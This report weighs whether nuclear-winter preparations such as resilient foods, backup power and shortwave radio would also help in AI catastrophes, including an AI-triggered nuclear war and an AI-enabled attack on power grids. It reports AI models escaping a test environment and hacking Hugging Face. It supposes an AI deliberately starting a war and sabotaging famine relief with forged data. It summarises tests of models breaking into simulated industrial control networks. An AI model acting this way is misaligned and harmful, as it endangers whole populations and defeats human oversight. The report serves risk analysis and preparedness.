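# Does preparing for nuclear winter also protect against AI catastrophes?

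## What preparing for nuclear winter involves, and how to test it against other disasters

Nuclear winter is years of cold, dim and dry weather that could follow a nuclear war, when soot from burning cities spreads through the upper atmosphere and blocks some sunlight. Crops would fail in countries far from the fighting. A small group of researchers has worked out how people could eat, keep some electricity running and stay in contact through such a period. Some disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause would also cut off food, power or communications, so the same preparations might help, depending on what each disaster disrupts.

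According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, separate fires in a city with enough fuel can merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air lifts soot to great heights. Rain and settling remove particles from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years, because the stratosphere lies above the weather and its air mixes very little vertically. Land then cools quickly and oceans slowly. Cooling would begin within weeks and affect both hemispheres, with temperatures lowest two to three years after the war, according to the climate research that *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* summarises. Scientists still dispute how severe the cooling would be, in large part because they are unsure how much of a modern city would burn and how much of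 the soot would reach the stratosphere.

### Losing sunlight and losing infrastructure

Nuclear war is one of several events that could abruptly cut sunlight and crop yields worldwide. Researchers call such an event an "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario"; a plainer term is sunlight loss. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of how people could feed themselves during sunlight loss. It lists three causes: a nuclear war that burns many cities, a very large volcanic eruption, and the impact of a large asteroid or comet. In the most severe nuclear war that modellers have simulated, the world loses about 90% of its staple crops in the worst year.

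Their other scenario is infrastructure loss (in the literature, "global catastrophic infrastructure loss"), a failure of electricity and industry over a very large area for months or longer that does not block sunlight. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground could cause it, because the electromagnetic pulse disables grids and destroys circuits. So could a severe solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic deadly enough to keep workers away from power stations and ports. The review includes AI under both scenarios, as a possible contributor to nuclear war and as a risk factor for infrastructure loss through large-scale cybercrime and new biological weapons.

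Sunlight loss and infrastructure loss both cause hunger, but in different ways. Jehn (2024) explains in the essay *Resilient foods* that after sunlight loss, less energy reaches the fields. After infrastructure loss, sunlight is unchanged, but farmers run out of fertiliser, pesticides and eventually fuel, and yields of the main staples fall by roughly 35% to 48%.

Losing sunlight and losing infrastructure also affect different regions. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) ran both scenarios through a model of trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans. For the sunlight scenario, they chose a mid-sized nuclear war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, because its median wheat loss was close to that of infrastructure loss. Most countries still lost 50% to 100% of their food imports in the sunlight scenario, compared with 25% to 50% in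 the infrastructure one. Cold does the most damage at high northern latitudes, where the United States, Canada and Russia grow grain for export, and it leaves Australia as the only major wheat exporter. Shortages of fertiliser and fuel affect countries more evenly. The percentages are rough because the model is deliberately simple: each country's exports fall in line with its harvest, no new trade links form and no government bans exports. The difference in regional pattern is more reliable, since it comes from where the crops fail, and Jehn and colleagues conclude that the two scenarios need different strategies. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both at once.

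### Food

García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the world's food stocks would last about six months. Resilient foods are foods that people can keep producing, or quickly produce more of, when normal farming fails. Under the review's definition, a production method must be able to feed a significant share of humanity, keep working when resources are short, and expand before the stocks run out.

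The fastest measure is to feed people the crops that now go to animals and biofuels. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take a further 9%. If people ate all of these crops instead, the available calories would rise by about 70%, enough for up to 4 billion more people. Cattle and sheep could live partly on grass and straw. The obstacles are mostly administrative. For instance, biofuel rules in the United States and elsewhere require fixed volumes of fuel even when the harvest is poor.

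Most other options take at least 6 to 12 months to expand, according to *Low-tech solutions* by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the research organisation behind much of this literature. ALLFED's low-technology foods need little industry. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes, rapeseed and barley from northern countries to the tropics, which would stay frost-free even in a severe nuclear winter. Coastal communities could grow seaweed on ropes. Simple greenhouses made of plastic sheet over a wooden frame would extend the range of crops. People can also grind edible leaves, press out the juice and heat it until the protein separates, leaving a food with a texture like tofu.

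Industrial foods need factories and steady power. To make single-cell protein, operators feed natural gas, ammonia and minerals to bacteria in a heated tank, then dry the bacteria into a kind of flour. Paper mills could switch to breaking down wood and straw into sugar. García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger (2024) found in *Food Without Agriculture* that such methods can supply all the main nutrients, including amino acids and vitamins, without farming.

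| Food | Sunlight | Electricity and factories | Trade and other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected animal feed | A harvest, or existing stocks | Normal milling and transport | Exports from countries with a surplus; flexible biofuel rules |
| Relocated crops | Reduced sun is enough where there is no frost | Fuel and fertiliser for good yields | Seed and expertise from the north; land and labour in the tropics |
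| Seaweed | Reduced sun is enough | Rope-making and drying at scale | Boats, many workers, shipping from tropical coasts |
| Simple greenhouses | Needed; possibly too little in a severe case | Factories for plastic film | Timber and film; irrigation |
| Leaf protein | Green leaves, including crop waste | Almost none at village scale | Little trade; hard labour and tests for toxins |
| Single-cell protein | None | Steady power, gas and purpose-built plants | Ammonia and specialised equipment |
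| Sugar from plant fibre | None during production | Converted paper mills or biorefineries | Wood or straw, and enzymes |

Trade appears in nearly every row, and losing it would undo much of the benefit of the other preparations. García Martínez and colleagues cite modelling of a severe nuclear winter in which famine affects 32% to 85% of people if international food trade stops, even with several resilient foods in production.

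There are reasons to be cautious about these estimates. Most come from models and cost studies, and nobody has rehearsed a rapid expansion at anything like the necessary scale. Three of the review's four authors also hold positions at ALLFED, which helped fund the work. Estimates for seaweed vary widely. According to ALLFED's web page, it could supply enough calories for the entire world population in less than a year. The review reports a modelled 45% of human demand, and only about 10% at the cheapest production costs. Iodine limits how much untreated seaweed anyone can eat. The review and ALLFED also propose greenhouses for sunlight loss, but Jehn classes them as suitable for infrastructure loss and unsuitable when the sun dims. The review leaves open whether the plastic would block too much of the remaining light.

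### Power and communications

Food production, water pumping and transport all depend on electricity, so the second group of preparations covers backup power and grid recovery. Backup power comes from sources that work without the main grid, such as diesel generators, batteries, local solar panels, or microgrids (small networks that can run on their own). Grid recovery includes black start, which means restarting a dead grid without outside electricity. Many large power stations need outside electricity for their pumps and controls, so engineers must first start a few that don't, often hydroelectric ones, and then bring the others back in sequence.

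García Martínez and colleagues suggest meeting fuel shortages with wood gasifiers, which heat wood to release a gas that engines can burn. They also cite an estimate that severe sunlight loss could cut combined wind and solar generation by up to 59%. A village with solar panels would therefore fare much worse after a nuclear war than after a cyberattack on the grid, even though it would lose mains power in both cases.

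Communications make up the third group. The review proposes networks of shortwave radios, whose signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and cross oceans without cables, and satellites shielded against electromagnetic pulses. These would support the food plans, since farmers in the tropics would need instructions for crops they have never grown, and governments would need to agree on who ships what to whom. The review covers power and communications in much less detail than food. It mainly lists research projects for them, and most of what it describes is not available as a finished system that a country could buy.

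### How a catastrophe could end

All of this helps people survive a disaster and rebuild afterwards, so its value against AI depends on how an AI catastrophe might end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates outcomes that public debate tends to treat as the same.

- Severe but recoverable harm, in which people survive, societies keep or regain the capacities they need, and humans still direct their own affairs. The death toll may be enormous.
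- Irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Slow recovery does not count, even if it takes centuries.
- Extinction, in which no living humans remain. A war or famine that killed billions would fall short of this.
- Disempowerment, the permanent loss of human influence over the future, whether or not people survive and are fed.

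They also split the probability of a permanent outcome (any of the last three) into two parts. In simplified notation:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after a catastrophe. The authors give no numerical estimates, so this example uses invented numbers. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 0.8, the first term is 2%. If better food and power supplies raised Q to 0.9, the first term would halve to 1%.

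The last term would not change. It covers cases such as people gradually handing decisions to AI systems, with no famine or blackout, until they can no longer take those decisions back. Even within the first term, food can only help so much, because Q requires that survivors keep or regain real influence, and a well-fed population can lack that.

### Four questions

The disasters that AI might cause differ from one another as much as reduced sunlight differs from a power grid failure. The following test is a working tool for comparing them, not an established method.

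1. What has been lost? The answer may be sunlight, electricity, factories, trade, workers, income, trustworthy information or control over the machines themselves. Two disasters can both produce hunger and share nothing else.
2. Does the preparation replace it? A tank of protein-making bacteria stands in for sunlight and is useless without power. A hand press for leaves has the opposite strengths: it works in a blackout but needs something green to press.
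3. Does the preparation survive the cause? Planners often count backups as independent when they are not. Engineers call the result a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems at once. A pandemic that empties power stations, for example, would also keep away the technicians who run the emergency generators.
4. Is there an adversary who would respond to it? Soot falls out of the sky at the same rate whatever people do below. A hostile government, a criminal group or an AI system working against its operators could learn where the backups are and attack them next.

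A preparation that passes one question can still fail another, and a failure on the third or fourth may go unnoticed until the disaster happens.

### Trying the test on a volcanic eruption

A large volcanic eruption reduces sunlight without a war or AI. Its sulphur gases form fine particles in the stratosphere, which reflect sunlight. Büntgen, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2026), in *Volcanoes, Climate, and Society*, compared ice-core traces of 38 sulphur-rich eruptions between the years 1 and 1900 with temperatures reconstructed from tree rings. Northern summers outside the tropics cooled by 0.72°C on average, and only 24 of the eruptions coincided with cooling that stood out from ordinary variation. Historians widely link the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia to the "year without a summer" in parts of Europe and North America, but its cooling was slight when averaged over the northern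 lands. Larger eruptions may not be proportionally worse. Younger reports simulations in which even super-eruptions cool the planet little more than the largest modern eruptions, though the size of the particles remains a major uncertainty.

A large volcanic eruption would cause the loss of part of one or more harvests in some regions, but power stations, factories and telephones outside the eruption area would keep working. Lynam (2025), in *Global Systemic Climate Shocks and Their Impacts on the International Food System*, simulated a Tambora-sized eruption today and found the heaviest losses in maize and rice, with the tropics and eastern Asia badly affected. North America and Europe had modest gains in maize, wheat and soya beans in the simulation, but the bad Western harvests of 1816, the year after Tambora erupted, are a reason for caution about that result.

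Several preparations would replace lost food. The most obvious is redirecting animal feed to people, which García Martínez and colleagues recommend, together with keeping trade open, when sunlight loss is mild and supplies are little disrupted. Grain stores would also help, since maize prices in Lynam's model swung up to five times as much when stocks were low as when they were high. Crop relocation looks less useful, because plans for nuclear winter move hardy crops towards the tropics to escape freezing in the north, and Lynam finds much of the damage in the tropics. Emergency generators and shortwave radios would be of little use outside the disaster zone.

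The useful measures would also still work after the eruption. Cooling of this size does not stop lorries, mills or ports, and factories making industrial foods could run normally. But any factories not built before the eruption might open only after the worst summers had passed.

An eruption is an easy case on the last question, since nobody directs it or will try to defeat the response. But people acting in their own interest can still make matters worse. Lynam warns that export restrictions in eastern Asia could deepen hunger in African countries that rely on imports. García Martínez and colleagues propose making trade agreements before any catastrophe, but accept that governments may break them in a crisis if nobody can enforce them.

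## A nuclear war that AI helps to start

These preparations fit nuclear war better than any other AI-related disaster, because researchers designed most of them for it. Soot affects the climate in the same way whatever started the war, so if a president launched missiles because of a false warning from an AI system, crops would fail in the same countries, and for as many years, as after a war over a disputed border.

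### How AI could make war more likely

AI could help start a nuclear war by deceiving leaders, giving them bad advice, breaking into weapons systems or speeding up an arms race. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems are already dangerous because, in a crisis, they could reinforce leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm people with information. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists decisions based on wrong information among the dangers that Cold War crises revealed. Seizing the weapons directly looks much harder. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, stresses the difficulty of gaining remote and covert control of nuclear command networks, though intrusions could still confuse decisions in a crisis. AI models can break into civilian systems. *How AI Could Kill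 Us All* (Klare, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. ALLFED says the race to develop AI may itself raise the risk of nuclear conflict. Experts ranked AI in nuclear weapons systems first among 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe, according to results Cremades (2026) announced in November. All of this is expert judgement, and none of it measures how much AI adds to the risk.

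The case for preparing does not depend on that measurement. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of about 1% a year for nuclear war, compared with 0.01% for a supervolcano and 0.0001% for a large asteroid or comet. Bunn points out that even a 0.1% annual chance adds up. Over a century it comes to nearly 10%, and a 1% annual chance comes to 63%. Many of those wars would be too small to cause a severe winter. Still, anything that makes war more likely, including AI, makes stored food and tested food factories proportionally more valuable.

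### From soot to famine

The severe case researchers study most is a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. In Rivers and colleagues' version, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in May, each with the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT, and the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands are on average 16°C colder and receive 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain. The disruption can last 10 to 15 years, longer than after a comparable volcanic eruption, because soot from firestorms rises higher than volcanic particles. Rutgers' *Nuclear Winter Would Threaten Nearly Everyone on Earth* summarises another simulation of such a war, in which much of the northern hemisphere's land is below freezing in summer and some areas lose nearly 90% of their growing season.

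Modellers then run these conditions through crop models. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulated six major crops at three levels of soot, assuming farmers plant as they do now. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reports a first-year loss of about 12% across maize, wheat, rice and soya beans for a smaller war between India and Pakistan.

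| Soot in the stratosphere | Crop production lost | Share of a normal harvest left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 12% (first year, four crops) | 88% |
| 16 million tonnes | 23% (worst year) | 77% |
| 47 million tonnes | 53% (worst year) | 47% |
| 150 million tonnes | 85% (worst year) | 15% |

Other estimates of the worst case are similar. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that 150 million tonnes of soot cut maize production by 80% in its model, even with a switch to faster-maturing varieties. Production took at least seven years to recover. Rivers and colleagues cite an 89% loss across all crops, and ALLFED uses a range of 80% to 90%.

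The food supply in a nuclear winter would depend heavily on the amount of soot. People directly eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories. By a rough calculation, if the entire remaining harvest went to people, 16 million tonnes of soot would still leave more crop calories than they directly eat now. With 47 million tonnes, the harvest would fall somewhat short of that amount, and with 150 million tonnes it would supply little more than a quarter of it. The calculation is optimistic because it ignores lost meat and milk and assumes that food reaches whoever needs it.

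Robock and colleagues estimate that about 6 billion people would die of hunger after the largest war, and that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion after smaller ones. For the 6 billion figure, they assume that people adapt by wasting no food, eating half of all livestock in the first year and eating much of the animals' feed themselves. They also assume that international trade stops and that nobody produces any new kind of food. Such a famine would still leave survivors, and RAND, a US research organisation, has judged a single nuclear winter unlikely to cause human extinction.

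### What each measure adds

Rivers and colleagues, most of whom work at ALLFED, tested how far the food system could adapt to the 150-million-tonne case. Their model tracks food supplies month by month for ten years and searches for the way of using them that leaves the fewest people hungry. It treats each country separately if trade stops, and the whole world as one pool if trade continues. The percentages below show the share of people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing.

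| Measures in place (each row adds to the one above) | Food trade stops | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; crops redirected from biofuels after 6 months and from animals after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, so that stocks and preserved meat last into the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People's minimum needs met before any crops go to animals or biofuels | 51% | 69% |
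| Five resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

(A dash marks a step that the paper's text does not quantify separately.)

The last row covers cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses, sugar from plant fibre and protein from gas-fed bacteria. Without trade, each adds between 2 and 6 percentage points. Crops, seaweed and greenhouses feed the most people in the tropics. Further north the ground freezes, so most of the gain comes from sugar and protein made in factories.

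Trade and new foods help far more together than separately. The five foods add 17 points when borders close and 40 when they stay open. A tropical island that grows more seaweed than its people can eat has to export the surplus for it to be useful. Trade is also easier to sustain when food is less scarce, and Rivers and colleagues expect countries to export more willingly if they know they can produce more.

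The right-hand column is therefore attractive, but it is less realistic because it assumes a single global pool, in which grain moves to wherever people are hungriest, whatever they can pay. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–2008, 2020 and 2022 over far smaller shocks, and Rivers and colleagues think that bans by a few large exporters could spread to most countries. They expect most food trade to stop unless governments have agreed beforehand to maintain it. Even without bans, exporters might have little to sell. Jehn and colleagues modelled severe import losses with only a quarter of the soot assumed here.

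Some of the gains in the left-hand column depend on governments too. Rising prices would push farmers to sell feed grain for human food, but Rivers and colleagues doubt that this would happen within the first 6 to 12 months without legislation. Rationing also has to begin while shops are still stocked. Without rationing, the new foods add only 11 points. Timing matters most in countries with small reserves. In Nigeria, for example, people run short within the first six months, before most of the new foods arrive. The Second World War offers a precedent for fast government action, though without a frozen summer. British, Belgian and Dutch farmers switched from cash crops and livestock to staples, and rationing improved the diets of the poorest people in Britain.

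### Can the crops and factories deliver?

Crop relocation has the strongest support of the new food measures, although estimates of its benefit differ. Rivers and colleagues assume that it starts to raise yields after ten months and lifts production in the coldest year from 11% of normal to 17%. Blouin and colleagues' crop study is more optimistic, with roughly double the output at 150 million tonnes of soot, but they still expect widespread famine. They also found that the best crops depend on the severity of the winter. Farmers should plant more rice and maize in mild cooling, since these yield more calories but grow best in warmth, and switch to hardy crops such as rapeseed if the cooling is severe. Governments would therefore need a reliable estimate of the soot before the first planting season, or they could send farmers the wrong seed.

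All of these estimates rely on crop models that nobody had checked under nuclear winter conditions until recently. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (2026), Blouin, Abrams and colleagues grew wheat, rapeseed and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under tropical conditions, at 18–20°C, all three produced usable harvests, and wheat reached about 60% of the global average yield. In the chamber simulating a temperate site, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers recovered some grain by hand, but a combine harvester would leave much of a flattened crop in the field. The wheat stayed upright in a brighter control chamber, and rapeseed tolerated the dim light.

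The experiment was small, with three pots for each wheat treatment in the tropical chamber and single pots of rapeseed and potato. Its results support the plan to move farming towards the tropics and suggest that existing models overestimate how well cereals would grow further north.

Seaweed production would be limited by how fast rope can be made. Rivers and colleagues calculate that supplying close to 10% of human calories would require building 2,100 square kilometres of seaweed farms a day, using 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope. The world made about 224 tonnes a day in 2016. There is enough plastic for the rope, but there are too few machines to twist it. Drying the harvest in cold, damp air would also be difficult. ALLFED has sought money for a simple rope twister that anyone could copy. Its appeal put the cost at $170,000, which is a small sum for removing such a large bottleneck.

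The industrial foods would need more preparation. Rivers and colleagues assume that before the war, governments or donors spend $30 million to $300 million on research, plans and pilot plants. ALLFED estimated that converting one university's small paper-making plant to produce sugar would cost about $2.2 million and take four years. Engineers who started that work after a war would finish too late for the worst winters.

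### How much soot would a war produce?

All the famine figures assume a certain amount of soot, so agreement between crop models is not evidence that a war would produce that much. An influential 1990 estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc ranged from 20 million to 290 million tonnes of soot. Sceptics argue that modern concrete cities would burn less fiercely than the wooden ones of the 1940s, that collapsed buildings would smother some of the fuel, and that much of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Researchers who expect a severe winter reply that moisture condensing in the smoke column releases heat, which lifts the soot higher than it rises in simulations that leave out moisture.

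The National Academies committee left the question open. It ran no simulations of its own and did not link any particular war to a predicted outcome. It found that researchers know too little about what modern cities contain, how fire spreads through damaged buildings and how much soot the rain would wash out. The climate models themselves are better supported. The committee recommended that several groups run the same scenarios on different models and compare the results.

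The committee described wars that it considered plausible starting points for such work. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed in the 150-million-tonne case, and not all of its targets are cities. The others involve 400, 150 and a single warhead. The committee assumed that each country would fire about half its stockpile. On that basis, 150 million tonnes looks like a worst case to prepare for and a poor guide to the effects of a typical nuclear war. Rivers and colleagues also treat it as the worst plausible shock.

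Results for smaller amounts of soot are less settled than the table above might suggest. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) used a Canadian climate model not previously applied to nuclear war. They simulated injecting 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of it never rose above about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. In the weakest case, the world's surface warmed slightly in the first northern summer, then cooled for years.

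Robock, whose simulations have shaped this field since the 1980s, called for major revisions in his review of the study. He wrote that the soot disappeared much faster than in earlier models and that the paper had not explained the warming. A second reviewer objected that three of the four soot levels had only three simulations each, too few to separate the effect from ordinary variation. For now, the warming is a reason to run more models, but only weak evidence that winters would be mild. No recent fire was large enough to settle the question by observation. According to Cheung and colleagues, the Australian wildfires of 2019 put about 20,000 tonnes of black carbon into the stratosphere, and the smallest nuclear case in their study has more than 500 times as much.

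Even if the climate effects are smaller than the worst case, the harm to people may be greater than the models estimate for any given amount of soot. Robock and colleagues note that the famine estimates leave out damage to transport, fertiliser supply, seeds and social order, as well as fallout and the stronger ultraviolet light caused by ozone loss. A United Nations expert panel is due to report on all these effects in 2027.

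Because the size of a nuclear war is uncertain, a government has reason to favour measures that would help after both small and large wars, such as trade agreements and rules for redirecting animal feed. Large-scale production of industrial foods would be most valuable after a very large war, but pilot plants are cheap enough to justify building anyway.

Preparing for nuclear winter could conceivably do harm if it made leaders less afraid of war. Robock and colleagues say the prospect of nuclear winter helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race. But a leader who read the food studies closely would find little comfort in them, because nearly a third of humanity would go unfed if trade stopped, even with every measure in place.

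### Why a war is harder than lost sunlight

Rivers and colleagues describe their percentages as an upper limit. Their model includes the cold and the darkness but leaves out the war itself and its effects on finance, non-food trade, power supplies and water pipes. Those omissions would matter little for a volcanic eruption, but after a nuclear war the damage they leave out could determine how many people survive.

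*Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates the damage to industry from the locations of factories and historical evidence on how local losses spread through supply chains. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy only about 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, but global industrial output could fall by 25%. Factories far from any explosion would stop when they could no longer get parts or chemicals from destroyed ones. Electromagnetic pulses could make the loss much worse, though Blouin and colleagues consider their effects poorly understood.

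A fall of 25% would leave most of the world's industry running, but the food response needs industry to do new things quickly, such as make 300 times more rope, cover 190 million hectares with plastic greenhouses and build factories for gas-fed bacteria. These projects would compete with repairs and armies for the same materials. Crop relocation would also be harder in this war, because the northern countries that would supply the seed and expertise would be fighting or under attack.

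The food models also omit damage to water supplies. *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario* (Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues, 2025) found that in a severe winter the ground would freeze deeply enough to threaten up to 9 million kilometres of urban water pipes. More than 2 billion people in 92 countries could lose their piped supply. Piling soil over the pipes would be a cheap partial solution, which *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* (Williams, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calculated could reduce the number of people affected by up to about 90%. Heating cables would also work, but manufacturers make only a fraction of the length required. Cities would need to choose which pipes to cover first and cover them before the ground froze.

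Damage could also reach countries that no missile struck. *Global Nuclear Effects*, a paper by Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), warns that the use of a single nuclear weapon could disrupt markets, supply chains and digital networks around the world. Nick Ritchie of the University of York develops the argument in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, which NTI published in October 2026. Food, water, energy, trade and finance systems depend closely on one another and are built for efficiency, with little spare capacity. Even a limited nuclear exchange could therefore sharply raise food prices, bring down water and power systems, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. Ritchie concludes that countries should work on resilience as well as prevention. His paper draws together existing research on disasters and collapse,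 so it is better evidence of how damage could spread than of how much there would be.

The hardest case is a war that also destroys the power grid and most industry. Farmers would face the cold without the fertiliser and fuel that keep yields high. *Cropland Expansion in a Nuclear Winter with Loss of Industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, listed by ALLFED) estimates how much food people could grow with draught animals instead of tractors, on today's fields and on newly cleared land. Research on this combination began late. ALLFED had earlier appealed for about $500,000 to start it, and said that a nuclear war would probably bring electromagnetic attacks in the United States and the European Union. In 2025 the organisation lost a large part of its funding and had to halve its budget.

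A country's position in the war therefore changes which preparations are useful. Australia and Argentina could expect to have working factories and surplus food, so they could focus mostly on trade and new production. A country that expected to be a target would need ways to produce food and supply water without a power grid, even if they yielded less.

### If an AI started the war on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI plays no part after the war starts. But an AI system that was aiming for war, or serving people who were, might still be running afterwards and could attack the relief effort. The soot and crop losses would be the same, but the food response would also have to withstand deliberate attacks.

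Rivers and colleagues' model doesn't include an attacker, but their results give a rough idea of how much damage one could do. If an attacker stopped international trade, the share of people fed would fall from 109% to 68%. If the attacker also kept the five new foods from reaching scale, it would fall to 51%. Breaking rationing and the rules that put people before animals as well would bring it down to 29%. An attacker would not have to sink ships to stop trade. Forged harvest figures, or a convincing false report that one large exporter was about to close its borders, might set off the spread of export bans that Rivers and colleagues already fear. Banks, ports and grain traders also run on ordinary commercial networks, which are easier to break into than nuclear command systems.

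The measures that help most in the model are often the easiest to attack. A few dozen large protein plants, with computer-controlled tanks and a single gas supply, would be easy to find and disable. Feed grain on thousands of farms, seed that farmers already hold and soil heaped over a water main are much harder to attack from a distance. Governments that take this threat seriously should put these simpler measures in place widely before a war and make sure people can keep them going with only paper instructions. However, simple local measures cannot feed most northern countries through a severe nuclear winter.

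This case may be less likely than an accidental war. Current AI systems depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, so the electromagnetic pulses and lost industrial output from a nuclear war would harm the AI that started it as well as its victims. That argument fails if the system does not value its own survival, if people are directing it, or if it misjudges how far the war will spread. In any of these cases, food stocks would save lives, but survivors would still have to find a way to shut the AI down.

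## An AI-enabled attack on the power grid

Unlike nuclear winter, an attack on the power grid would not block sunlight, so crops would keep growing until farmers ran short of fuel and fertiliser. Water pumping, hospital care, refrigeration and phone service would be disrupted first. Most of the new foods designed for nuclear winter would therefore be of little use at first, and backup power and grid recovery would matter most. How much these preparations could help depends mainly on how long the outage lasts. The best-documented cyberattacks on grids cut power for hours, which ordinary generators can cover. An outage lasting months would exhaust most existing backup systems.

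### What AI systems can do to industrial controls

Power companies run their stations and substations with industrial control systems, the computers that open switches, start pumps and read gauges. Intruders usually have to break into a company's office network and then cross into the industrial one. During 2026, AI models improved quickly at both steps.

In April the British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, on simulated networks. It was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, but it could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial controls. According to The Decoder, the model stalled in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. By May, according to gentic.news,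 a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company-network attack, which takes human experts about 20 hours, in 6 of 10.

Later tests used industrial equipment, which the industry calls operational technology (OT). *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in an isolated laboratory run by the US contractor Booz Allen. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Utilities use many different combinations of equipment, so hackers have had to study each target separately, which has helped to protect grids from a single attack that works everywhere. This protection weakens if AI agents can work out an unfamiliar system in minutes.

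Results for planning attacks vary more. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about possible industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. A company can block misuse of a model on its own servers but not of downloaded copies, so the open-weight scores may matter most for how widely these abilities spread. Nobody carried out the plans, but a Frenos founder thought that better tools around the models would have raised their scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using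 key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a similar finding about Claude and the controllers that water utilities use.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the latest government test, in which two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulation in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company's office network, not a power grid. The network is more secure than the one Mythos completed in April, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that the evaluators had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model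 a head start.

These results make it likely that AI could help attackers break into more utilities, faster and at lower cost. They are much weaker evidence that it could help them cause blackouts, because none of the tests involved a working grid with engineers trying to keep it running.

### What has happened to real grids

Hackers caused the first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack in December 2015, when they broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. But the attack had damaged the companies' control equipment, so they had to run parts of their networks manually for months. A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In October 2022, hackers caused another outage in Ukraine during a wave of Russian missile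 strikes.

In December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's national cyber response team found that the attackers had damaged control equipment and cut the farms' links to the grid operator. The farms kept generating electricity and homes kept their heating. Resilience planners often count small renewable sites as backup, but many of these sites use the same models of control equipment, so one weakness can expose dozens of them.

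Much larger blackouts have happened without an attacker. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further until the whole system collapsed. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack. Engineers restarted hydroelectric stations and brought in electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission grid was working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

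Recovery was fast because the equipment was largely undamaged and the neighbouring countries still had power. An attacker who could cause the same collapse might cut power to tens of millions of people, but probably for less than a day. An attack on several countries at once would be harder to recover from, since none of them could count on help from the others.

### What turns hours into months

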